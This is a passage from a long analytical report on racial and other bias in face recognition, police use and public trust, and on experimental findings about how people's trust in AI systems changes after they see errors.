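The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. In NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which used the same volunteers and gallery, the new algorithm produced no missed or false matches in any group across a fairly wide range of thresholds. Differences reappeared outside that range. At a very strict threshold, for instance, it found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of white people and 92.5% of Black people. This is strong evidence that unequal errors are not inevitable on good photos. However, most of the test photos were sharp and showed the person facing the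 camera, while an image from a shop's security camera may be blurred and taken from an angle.

NPL has since tested a live system, which compares faces in the street with a watchlist. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found that at a threshold of 55 the system recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist. With 18,000 faces on the list, it raised a false alert for about one in 5,700 passers-by who weren't on it. NPL considered the system fair at that setting because the differences between groups were not statistically significant, but unfair at a threshold of 50 with the same watchlist.

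The favourable result needs some caution because only three volunteers triggered a false alert at the higher setting, even with a watchlist of 180,000. Two were Black and one was Asian. If the errors had fallen at random, there would still have been about a one in five chance that none of the three would be white. Three cases are too few to show whether the system is biased. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live face recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

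### Whether training data caused the false matches

NIST lists under-representation in the training photos as one possible cause of unequal false match rates. A network trained on many faces from one group and few from another may miss the features that distinguish people in the second group, and so give two different people in that group a high similarity score.

The results from Chinese algorithms are good evidence that training data contributes to these errors. East Asian faces were among the hardest for most systems but easy for several developed in China, where developers would have had plenty of East Asian photos. The systems were tested on the same faces, so facial features alone can't explain the errors. Researchers had noticed a similar pattern in 2011. However, Grother and colleagues did not know what data any developer had trained on and did not try to establish causes. The comparison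 also concerns East Asian faces, so it supports the same explanation for Black faces only by analogy.

Experiments that change the training data give more direct evidence. In *Face Recognition Performance* (2012), Klare, Burge and colleagues trained an algorithm on faces from a single racial group and found that it became more accurate on that group. Training on an evenly mixed set also worked well for everyone. But two other algorithms, which used fixed formulas and no training, also did worse on Black people, women and people aged 18 to 30. Gaps in training data can't explain those errors, so other causes can exist. Neural networks have since replaced these methods, so the result doesn't show how large those causes are today.

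Later experiments with neural networks also found that balanced data did not eliminate the gap. For *Mitigating Bias in Face Recognition Using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Wang and Deng assembled a training set with about 7,000 people from each of four groups: African, Asian, Indian and white. Ordinary networks trained on it still recognised white faces best. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues found that training only on African faces produced smaller differences between groups than training on a balanced set.

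Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained a network 42 times with different proportions of men and women. They also found that training on equal numbers did not make the network equally accurate for both sexes. The gap was smallest when the training set contained more men than women, the opposite of what we would expect if the gap came from having too few women in the training data.

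These experiments don't rule out training data as a cause. Coverage depends on variety as well as quantity, and 7,000 celebrities photographed by professionals may represent one group's range of ages, hairstyles and lighting much better than another's. Gwilliam and colleagues found that changing the make-up of the data changed the bias, which suggests that the make-up matters a great deal, but also that a developer can't work out the right mixture by counting the people in each group. Gaps in training data probably caused a substantial part of the difference in false matches, but nobody can reliably estimate how much for commercial products whose training data are secret.

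Developers also had little reason to look for the problem. Grother and colleagues observed that companies in NIST's tests competed mainly to reduce false non-matches overall. An algorithm could rise in the rankings while its false matches remained concentrated in a few groups, much as a chatbot can score well on average while failing in Amharic. The researchers suggest several remedies, including more diverse training data, higher thresholds, and features fine enough to tell twins apart.

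### Photographs and cameras

False non-matches have a different main cause, which is problems with the photo. NIST gives the example of a camera that underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin. A camera set at the wrong height for very tall or short people also causes errors because it captures the face at an angle.

NIST's 2019 test shows how much photo conditions matter. Black people had the lowest false non-match rate on police mugshots, which are taken with equipment and lighting designed to suit all skin colours. On hurried photos from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups are different people and the time between photos may also have differed. But NIST ran the same algorithms on both sets of photos, and a fault in their training would be expected to affect the mugshot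 results too.

Camera makers may have contributed to these errors. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that manufacturers often choose default settings that expose lighter skin better than darker skin. Collecting more photos of dark-skinned people with a badly adjusted camera would add more poor photos to the training data, and the same camera would still take poor photos when the system was in use.

Better photography helps much less with false matches. Grother and colleagues found large differences in false match rates even on high-quality portraits, because an algorithm can mistake one person for another in perfect light too.

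### What the police add

The police decide which algorithm to buy, where to set the threshold, whose photos to keep and what to do with a match. Each decision can increase or reduce the harm an algorithm does, and some bad ones have contributed to wrongful arrests.

British police disagreed over where to set the threshold. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in the national database in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

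Some of the lost leads must have been real, especially where the photo was poor. Others would have sent officers after the wrong person, and the figures don't show how many there were of each. So the council dropped a change it knew reduced bias, without published evidence of how many genuine suspects the change was causing police to miss.

The Home Office and the council would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. According to the official summary, however, the system at the police's setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the gallery. In NPL's results, it reaches that rate only at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where Black and Asian people had many more false matches than white people. The Home Office says the bias occurs "in a limited set of circumstances", but these seem to have included ordinary police searches.

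Many investigators search without a similarity threshold, so the system returns the 50 or so most similar faces, however unlike the suspect they are, and a person looks through them. Every search for someone outside the gallery then produces false candidates, whatever the suspect's race, and the outcome depends on the reviewer. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people are often poor at comparing unfamiliar faces and that their accuracy varies with the race and sex of both the viewer and the person in the photo. Human review is therefore a weaker safeguard for some groups than for others.

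Even if an algorithm is equally accurate for every group, a search will tend to produce more false matches from a group with more photos in the gallery, and changing the training data would not correct that imbalance. Suppose a gallery of a million faces includes 100,000 Black men similar in age and background to a suspect, and the false match rate among them is 0.00003. A search for him would produce about three false matches from that group. If the police arrested such men three times as often, and so kept 300,000 of their photos, the search would produce about nine. *Gender Shades* cites a 2016 investigation of 100 American police departments by Garvie and colleagues, which found that officers were more likely to stop African Americans and to run face searches on them.

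British police rules let officers use a match as a lead but not as evidence. A trained operator and an investigator must both review it and look for other evidence before acting. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators didn't know this, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. Others made too few further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on the match that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also said the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

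Some of the errors began with the photo an officer chose. Inspectors found that users had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces, which made a reliable match less likely. Police had also kept custody photos they should have deleted, so a person could turn up in a search only because of one of those photos.

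## What the face recognition failures did to public trust

There is little sign of a general collapse in public trust after face recognition's well-documented failures on Black faces, although many people remember one. Several American cities banned the police from using the technology, and three large companies stopped selling it to them. But most of the public continued to support police use, and the police used it more. Black people were warier than white people, partly because of the errors and probably also because of their experience of the police.

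### Lawmakers and suppliers

Buolamwini and Gebru published their audit in February 2018. That July, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photos of members of Congress with a gallery of mugshots. It wrongly matched 28 members, a disproportionate number of whom were people of colour. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the argument that followed. Amazon said the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80% rather than the 99% Amazon recommended for police work, and that the gallery might have contained too many people of colour. The ACLU replied that it was dangerous to sell a product so inaccurate at its default setting.

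In May 2019, San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its police and other agencies from using face recognition. Other cities followed, including Boston and Portland, Oregon. In June 2020, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until there was a national law governing it.

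All three companies acted within three weeks of the police killing of George Floyd, and IBM presented its decision as a stand against mass surveillance and racial profiling. IBM and Microsoft had already greatly reduced the errors that the first audit found in their gender classification products. So although the audits had made face recognition controversial, the companies seem to have acted when they did because of the protests against the police. After the withdrawals, police could still buy face recognition from plenty of other suppliers, such as Clearview AI.

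Lawmakers never agreed on what to do about face recognition. Ford (2021) reports that Maine limited public agencies to a few specified uses, while the mayor of West Lafayette, Indiana, vetoed a ban. Lazzaro (2025) reports in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* that Virginia and New Orleans later reversed their bans. Lawmakers there may not have trusted the technology any more than before, since worries about crime could have outweighed their doubts.

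London's politicians are divided too. In February 2026, a Green member of the London Assembly published a report calling for a pause in the Metropolitan Police's expansion of live face recognition, partly because of its effect on Black and brown communities. In July, the Assembly said it supported the technology if police used it lawfully and transparently (*Mayor should gauge London Boroughs’ support for Live Facial Recognition*, 2026).

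### The wrongful arrests

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and children and held him for 30 hours. A face recognition search had matched him to a surveillance photo of a shoplifter. Williams, who is Black, held the photo up to his face and told the officers he hoped they didn't think all Black people looked alike. Prosecutors dropped the charges. The public learned of the case only in late June, after the companies' announcements, so the case can't have prompted them.

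Police had arrested two other Black men, Michael Oliver and Nijeer Parks, in similar circumstances the year before. They later held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a face recognition search based on a grainy picture of a man in a hood. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. It also describes a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

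The true number of mistaken arrests is unknown, partly because prosecutors don't have to tell defendants that a face recognition search led to them. The nine known cases are few compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York police made with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it, but nobody knows how many of those arrests were mistakes.

A Washington Post investigation that Lazzaro summarises covered the wrongful arrests of eight people, seven of them Black. In six cases, police had not checked the suspect's alibi. In two, they had ignored evidence that contradicted the match, including, in one case, DNA and fingerprints that pointed to someone else. Some officers described unconfirmed results as a "100% match". Years after the audits, these officers still trusted face recognition far more than its accuracy justified.

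Similar cases have begun to appear in Britain. POST, the office that briefs Parliament on science and technology, reports that a face recognition search contributed to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

### The buyers

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. It installed the system mainly in neighbourhoods that were disproportionately non-white, used poor-quality photos and trained its staff badly. Employees confronted innocent customers, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years, noting that false matches were more common in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities.

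The ban applied only to Rite Aid. Other retailers, including the supermarket chain Wegmans, still use face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. About a tenth of American police departments use it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. (The figure of 18,000 departments that the chair of a congressional subcommittee gave in 2021 is roughly the total number in the country.) Immigration and Customs Enforcement now uses face recognition to identify people and check their immigration status.

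An estimated 131 million Americans use face recognition every day, mostly to unlock phones and banking apps. This shows that people find it convenient, but it is little evidence of whether they trust the police with it. Phone owners choose to use the system and can type a passcode if it fails, whereas people whose photos come up in a police search have no such choice.

Police use of face recognition has grown quickly in Britain. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live face recognition by March 2026, and the government plans to buy 40 more camera vans so that every force can. In 2025 the Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3.5 million faces and made 1,010 arrests as a result, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. Police kept expanding their use of the technology after their leaders learned that the national database's algorithm was biased. This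 is strong evidence that the buyers still trusted the technology, or at least thought its benefits outweighed its errors.

### What the public thinks

Surveys show that most people support police use of face recognition, with reservations. Smith (2019), in *More Than Half of U.S. Adults Trust Law Enforcement*, reports a Pew survey from June 2019, and Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* covers another from November 2021. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, published the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019) and, with the Alan Turing Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Some of the questions allow a comparison with Black or minority ethnic respondents:

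| Survey | People asked | View of police use | Everyone | Black respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2019 | 4,272 US adults | Trust police to use it responsibly | 56% | 43% |
| Pew, November 2021 | 10,260 US adults | Widespread use would make policing fairer | 34% | 22% |
| Ada Lovelace, July 2019 | 4,109 people in the UK | Comfortable with it | 67% | 61% (all ethnic minorities) |
| Ada Lovelace, November 2024 | 3,513 UK adults | Concerned about it | 39% | 57% |

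The questions differ, so the table can't show whether opinion changed. On the broadest question Pew asked in 2021, 46% of Americans thought widespread police use of face recognition would be good for society, 27% thought it would be bad, and the rest weren't sure. In the 2024 British survey, 91% thought police use was beneficial, including many of those who were concerned about it.

In a January 2025 Home Office survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales, 64% supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it (*Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, 2025). The government has an interest in that result, but POST reports that independent researchers have found similar results.

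Wording and context can greatly change how people answer surveys about face recognition. In July 2019, 70% of people in the Ada Lovelace survey said police should be allowed to use it in criminal investigations, assuming "appropriate safeguards". Three months later, The Star's *Britons say they oppose police use of facial recognition tech* (2019) reported a poll in which almost two in three Britons disagreed with police using AI such as face recognition to identify suspects. Public opinion is unlikely to have reversed in three months, so anyone who claims that trust has collapsed needs answers to the same question at different times.

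The Ada Lovelace Institute asked some of the same questions in its 2022–23 and 2024 surveys. Belief in the benefits of police face recognition rose slightly, but concern rose more. The institute scored each technology by subtracting people's concern from the benefit they saw in it, and the average score for police face recognition fell only from 1.23 to 1.17. Concern also rose about every other use of AI that both surveys covered, including driverless cars and the assessment of welfare claims, so the change probably wasn't due mainly to errors on Black faces.

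The clearest recent fall is in London. In the year to June 2026, 77% of Londoners supported live face recognition to identify violent criminals, down from 84% a year earlier, according to the London Datastore, the city's public data site. Support was 80% in response to a similar question about serious criminals in late 2022. During the latest fall, the public learned of bias in the national database's algorithm, and the Metropolitan Police scanned far more people in the street. Either could have caused the fall, and 77% is still a large majority.

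Trends in American opinion are harder to judge. Biometric Update's *Tech optimism collides with public skepticism over FRT, AI in policing* cites a 2025 Pew finding that 55% of the public were highly concerned about bias in AI decisions. Pew asked about AI in general, so the figure doesn't show that trust in face recognition has fallen.

Much of the public's support may rest on ignorance of the errors. In the 2019 Pew survey, 73% of Americans thought face recognition was effective at identifying people. In the British survey that summer, 24% of those comfortable with police use said one reason was that the technology did not discriminate, for example by race or gender. The audits had been public for more than a year by then. Trust based on ignorance is unwarranted and might fall if people learned of the errors.

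### What Black people think

In 2019, 43% of Black Americans trusted the police to use face recognition responsibly, compared with 61% of white Americans. Part of that gap arose because more Black people had never heard of face recognition and so weren't counted as trusting anyone with it. Among people who gave an opinion, the figures were about 56% and 69%. Still, 47% of Black adults thought it acceptable for police to use face recognition to look for threats in public places, while 17% thought it unacceptable.

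In 2021, 28% of Black adults and 11% of white adults thought widespread police use of face recognition would definitely lead to more false arrests. The gap was wider on surveillance, with 48% of Black adults and 18% of white adults thinking police would definitely watch Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods more than others.

Black people in Britain are also more concerned than the public as a whole, though the 2024 survey included only 198 of them. The six-point difference for 2019 in the table is about as large as the margin of error for the 236 ethnic minority respondents. In London in late 2022, Black residents were five points less likely than average to support live face recognition for identifying serious criminals, but only one or two points less likely to support other uses, according to the London Datastore. Asian Londoners were more supportive than average.

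No survey from before the 2018 audits shows what these groups thought of police face recognition, so the differences may not reflect a loss of trust. Many Black people may have distrusted police use of face recognition from the start.

### Errors, surveillance and distrust of the police

None of these surveys separates the effect of the bias findings from that of other worries. To do that, researchers could tell a random half of respondents about the errors on Black faces and see whether their trust fell below that of the other half. Asking people what concerns them is less reliable, because they may not know what changed their minds.

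The Home Office survey did list bias as a separate concern. Only 20% of respondents chose it, while 68% chose misuse or hacking, 49% false identification, and 46% a lack of control over the data police collect. Some of those worried about false identification may have had racial bias in mind, but bias was far from the public's main concern, at least before the government published the test results for the national database.

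Support also depended heavily on trust in the police, ranging from 81% among people who trusted them completely to 30% among those who did not trust them at all. In a 2019 Ada Lovelace Institute survey, people who were uncomfortable with face recognition most often cited privacy and the spread of surveillance (68% each), followed by the lack of a way to opt out (62%) and distrust of the police (60%).

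The 2019 Pew survey suggests that Black Americans' distrust was largely about the police too. It found that 34% of Black Americans distrusted police with face recognition, compared with 27% of white Americans, while 34% of Black Americans distrusted technology companies with it, compared with 55% of white Americans. If errors on Black faces had been the main reason for Black Americans' distrust, we might expect it to extend to the companies that made the software. In Axios' *How AI police surveillance treats people of color* (2019), Clare Garvie, then a privacy expert at Georgetown Law, said people of colour were concerned because over-policing made them the most likely to encounter the technology.

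Errors do matter, though, and seem to matter more to the groups they affect. The 2024 Ada Lovelace survey found the following levels of concern:

| Concern about police use | Everyone | Black respondents | Asian respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accusations | 54% | 62% | 61% |
| Police relying on it too much | 57% | 66% | 58% |
| Collection and sharing of personal information | 56% | 59% | 60% |

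Black respondents differed most from the public over false accusations and police relying too much on the technology, both of which featured in the wrongful arrests. The sample was too small to measure those differences precisely. Concern about false accusations varied more with politics than with ethnicity. NatCen, the research centre that supplied the survey panel, reports that false accusations worried 63% of people with left-wing views and 45% of those with right-wing views.

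Better accuracy might not win over people who object to surveillance, and could even worry them more. In a 2019 survey, Americans who had heard a lot about face recognition were about twice as likely as those who had heard a little to think it very effective at identifying people. In a separate 2021 survey, those who had heard a lot about police use of face recognition were more likely than others to call that use a bad idea. The two views are compatible, because a system that recognises everyone correctly is also better at tracking them.

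Most people seem to both support the technology and worry about it. In an Opinium poll of 2,000 UK adults for the company Face Int, 61% feared that errors could implicate innocent people, and nearly as many saw live face recognition as a step towards a surveillance state, according to Ethical Marketing News' *Britons want a say on facial recognition*. EC1 Echo's *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout* reports that 70% of Londoners in Opinium's polling supported police use, but more than half wanted it limited to cases with a clear public benefit and strong safeguards.

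### How closely an arbiter of facts would resemble face recognition

An AI arbiter could fail in much the same way as face recognition. Developers train both on data that represent some groups poorly, and a good average score can hide the resulting errors. Outsiders have done much of the work of exposing these errors. Academics and the ACLU exposed them in face recognition, and fact-checkers and journalists are exposing them in chatbots.

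Errors in face recognition, however, are easier to prove than errors in a chatbot's answers. Whether two photos show the same person has an objectively correct answer, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, and Williams could hold the photo beside his own face. If a chatbot gets someone's family history wrong, that person may have only their word against a fluent answer, and many disputes have no agreed ground truth. Gaps in training data could therefore do harm for longer before the public noticed, and the people affected would have more trouble convincing anyone else.

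Text systems have an advantage over face recognition systems because they can search for evidence and show it to the reader. A face recognition system produces a similarity score, which gives the person it identifies no reasoning to dispute. Biometric Update's *Face recognition systems need to instill trust, but they do not* describes a proposal by NIST researchers Jonathon Phillips and Mark Przybocki to hold face recognition algorithms to the standards of a human expert. The systems would have to explain accurately how they reached a decision, in terms people could understand, and warn people when a task was outside their training.

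A chatbot can meet the requirement to give evidence more easily than a face recognition system can, and a newly published source can correct its answer without retraining. But it is no better at detecting when it lacks the information to answer, as its confident errors on thinly documented subjects show. The sources it displays may also not be the basis for its verdict.

Distrust of police face recognition doesn't seem to have made Black and Asian people in Britain distrust chatbots. In the 2024 survey, 80% of each group thought general-purpose language models were beneficial, compared with 63% of the public. The comparison doesn't account for other differences between the groups, such as age, and people who find a chatbot useful may not accept its verdict in a dispute. Still, people seem to judge uses of AI separately, so the reputation of face recognition doesn't reliably predict how they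 would respond to an AI arbiter.

Police don't need the consent of the people whose faces they search, so their use of face recognition could grow while Black people remained warier of it than others. Distrust within one group matters much more for an arbiter of facts, because both sides need to accept its verdict. Suppose people trusted an AI arbiter at the same rates as they trusted police with face recognition in 2019, which were 61% for white Americans and 43% for Black Americans. Two white Americans picked at random would both trust it about 37% of the time (0.61 × 0.61). A white and a Black American would both trust it about 26% of the time (0.61 × 0.43).

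A platform or a government could avoid this problem by imposing an AI system's verdicts. Face recognition would then be a much closer precedent, because the system could spread even if the people it misjudged never trusted it.

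## How people change their trust after an AI system errs

Unlike surveys about face recognition, experiments can show how a person's trust changes after an AI system makes a mistake, because researchers decide who sees the error. People who find out that an AI system was wrong usually trust it less, and often trust other AI systems less too. Many people never find out and may keep following a system that is wrong every time.

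### Giving up on a better forecaster

The best-known reaction is to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, for example about how well business school applicants would do as students. People who had watched the model forecast and err were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it beat the human forecaster.

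Later work narrowed the finding, suggesting that people dislike being stuck with an algorithm they have seen fail rather than algorithms in general. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) summarises research in which people who didn't know either adviser's record were about as willing to take advice from an algorithm as from a person. After bad advice, they turned away from the algorithm more than from the person, but not if the algorithm could learn. Dietvorst and his colleagues found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

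Recent experiments with generative AI found a milder reaction. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

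If the tool had kept the same success rate, an attempt would have been worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. That is a drop of 20 cents, but the bids fell by only six. People may have bid low for other reasons, such as a dislike of gambling or doubts about their own ability to write the instructions. Still, they didn't abandon the tool, and they undervalued it most when its success rate was highest.

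*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) also found that people adjust their estimates of an AI system's accuracy too little. In the experiment, 240 people used a simulated AI assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. As they saw how accurate it was, their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. If the assistant's mistakes justified lowering an estimate from 90% to 70%, a typical participant would have lowered it only to about 80%.

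These results are compatible with Dietvorst's, because his participants had to pick one forecaster or the other, and even a small loss of confidence can change a choice like that.

### From one AI system to the rest

An error can also reduce trust in systems that had nothing to do with it. This is error generalization, which Longoni and colleagues call algorithmic transference and tested in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one study, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after a recalculation. Half read that an algorithm had made the recalculation, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely another algorithm was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky, and the second group rated another person. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

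The same thing happened in a nationally representative sample and among people with a technical background. Most of the differences were between 0.3 and 0.7 standard deviations. At 0.3, a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the human story about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as alike. Participants rated how similar the algorithms or people doing such work were to each other, and the average was 5.60 out of 7 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. This gap statistically accounted for most of the extra generalization, while participants' scores on a test of AI knowledge made no difference. In another study, some participants read that the states' algorithms had little in common because different contractors had trained them. Their rating of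 the second algorithm was 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same asymmetry in four more experiments, reported in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, but they think people generalize from AI errors for a different reason, which is that they see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. The two explanations could both be right, because people who think AI systems are all alike and never improve have good reason to treat one system's failure as evidence about the rest.

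People may generalize blame as well. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) tested this in two experiments. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, people generalized from one AI's harmful behaviour to all AI systems more than they did for humans.

The evidence on how much one system's error reduces trust in other systems is limited. Longoni and colleagues' main studies compared an algorithm's failure with a person's but had no comparison group that read about no failure. Some of the difference may come from lower expectations of algorithms in the first place, although the study with the contractors counts against this. Participants also read short accounts of errors in government benefits, rather than using the systems themselves or choosing between chatbots.

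Trusting other AI systems less after one errs can be reasonable, because systems trained on similar text can share errors. Someone who notices that a chatbot has made up the origin of a rare surname has good reason to doubt other chatbots' answers about that surname. The same error is much weaker evidence about their answers on a well-known election.

People seem to carry their beliefs about an AI system from one subject to another. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants who rated the assistant 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, although its accuracy differed between the tasks. A chatbot acting as an arbiter could therefore gain unearned trust on village history by being right about national politics, or lose deserved trust on politics after an error about a village.

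### Mistakes a person wouldn't make

People also judge an error by how easy the question seems to them. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but it was no more likely to fail on the problems that people found hard. Participants asked to predict its answers still expected it to do worse on those problems. Their expectations fell further when they learned that it had failed on an easy problem than when they learned that it had failed on a hard one.

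A person who can't do simple sums probably can't do calculus, so it is sensible to judge people's ability at hard tasks by their mistakes on easy ones. This method works poorly for an AI system whose abilities follow a different pattern.

In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expectant parents real answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The answers had all missed the point of the question and were equally useless, but some were closer to what the user had wanted. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice about where in the car to install the seat doesn't help, but it is a more understandable mistake than advice about the best brand of baby food.

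The stranger mistakes reduced trust by 75% more than the understandable ones. Afterwards, participants could choose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, or one to parenting articles. Of those who had seen the strange mistakes, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group (about six people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) went on to use it, so the evidence about actual use is thin. Dewey was highly accurate overall, so the people it put off lost a useful source of advice.

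Anthis and colleagues expected the same result with their diagrams but didn't find it. People bid an average of 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Their participants saw ten attempts in rough order of difficulty, so they could probably tell where the tool failed. Dewey's readers saw only a few puzzling answers, which gave them little evidence of where errors would occur. If this explains why the results differed, people can tolerate strange errors from an AI system as long as they can predict them.

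Few users of a general chatbot can do that, because its errors occur across so many subjects. The errors that reduce trust the most may be the least important for an arbiter. Anyone can see that a chatbot has miscounted the letters in "strawberry", but hardly anyone would notice that it has given the wrong origin for a surname from a small language community.

### Following a model that is always wrong

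*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that people keep trusting AI systems that err. In each of its first three experiments, American students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Most then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In a student's first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time ("helpful"), half the time ("mixed", in the first two experiments only) or never ("unhelpful"). In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

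Some students learned the right answer after each conversation and others didn't. The first two experiments used a final question that the student was unsure about, and the model's answer to it was right about half the time. The third used the question that the student had been most confidently right about, so the model was always wrong. The table shows how often it won the student over in the final conversation:

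| Final question | Model's record | Students told the right answers | Students not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Helpful | 95% | 90% |
| Student unsure | Mixed | 80% | 88% |
| Student unsure | Unhelpful | 61% | 89% |
| Student sure and right | Helpful | 67% | 38% |
| Student sure and right | Unhelpful | 21% | 48% |

The model's record strongly affected how persuasive it was when students learned the right answers. Otherwise, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The unhelpful model's apparent advantage in the last row, 48% against 38%, could be due to chance.

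The 67% and 21% show that feedback makes people more careful with a bad system, but also that a good record made a model's next mistake more harmful. The 67% is the share of students whom a previously reliable model talked out of a correct answer, one they had been about 95% sure of on average.

Even students who knew that the model had been wrong four times often adopted its answers when they were unsure. In the first experiment, they did so 61% of the time, despite rating the unhelpful model's reliability at 2.5 out of 7. The researchers estimated that about 40% of students would have switched answers by chance, but the rest suggests that people can say they distrust a system and keep using its answers.

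Students without feedback still resisted some of the model's false arguments. In the third experiment, the model persuaded those who disagreed with it in 81% of the early conversations when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But students who had resisted its false arguments didn't become more sceptical of it later, so they seem to have rejected an answer without drawing any conclusion about the model.

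A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The participants were adults recruited online rather than students, and all of them learned the right answers. In the first conversation, before the advisers had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, and the human advisers persuaded 50%. By the last conversation, a GPT-5 adviser that had always been right succeeded 90% of the time, and one that had been right half the time succeeded 55% of the time. The corresponding figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, a gap too small to show a real difference.

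Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI systems and lose it only when they see clear evidence of errors. This fits with error generalization in one respect, because people considered past answers a better guide to the next one when the answers came from an AI system than when they came from a person.

The results may overstate how easily a chatbot would win over the loser of a real dispute. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and few people feel strongly about topics like the physics of a canoe. Someone defending a political party has more reason to resist. But people who consult an arbiter are often unsure of the answer, and participants gave way most easily when they were unsure.

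People can get feedback on an AI system by checking its answers, and in the Penn State experiment with a fake health assistant, trust fell only among those who did. People can't learn from a general warning, such as the icon some participants saw, that the answer in front of them is wrong. Where checking was optional, the people who clicked may also have already been more doubtful. McVerry reports that the researchers think a chatty manner works by weakening people's usual suspicion that machines lack human intuition.

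### Black users and speech recognition

People in a group that an AI system serves badly encounter more errors, and each error may affect them differently than it affects others. Speech recognition is the best-studied case. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are now old, but millions of people formed their first opinion of voice assistants by using them.

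In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (2023), Wenzel and colleagues tested how people react to a voice assistant's errors. They assigned 108 Black and white participants to a voice assistant with either a high or a low error rate. Black participants who got the high error rate felt more self-conscious, had lower self-esteem and rated the technology less favourably than Black participants who got the low one. White participants did not show the same pattern. One group can therefore lose more trust than another after the same number of errors, though the experiment was small and measured opinions, not later use.

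In a diary study by Mengesha and colleagues (2021), African American participants said that being misunderstood by speech recognition made them think about their race and where they came from, and feel that the technology wasn't built for them. A white user might blame the same error on a noisy room. Many of the Black participants changed how they spoke so that the system would understand them. Because they kept using it, a company that only counted users would not have learned how they felt.

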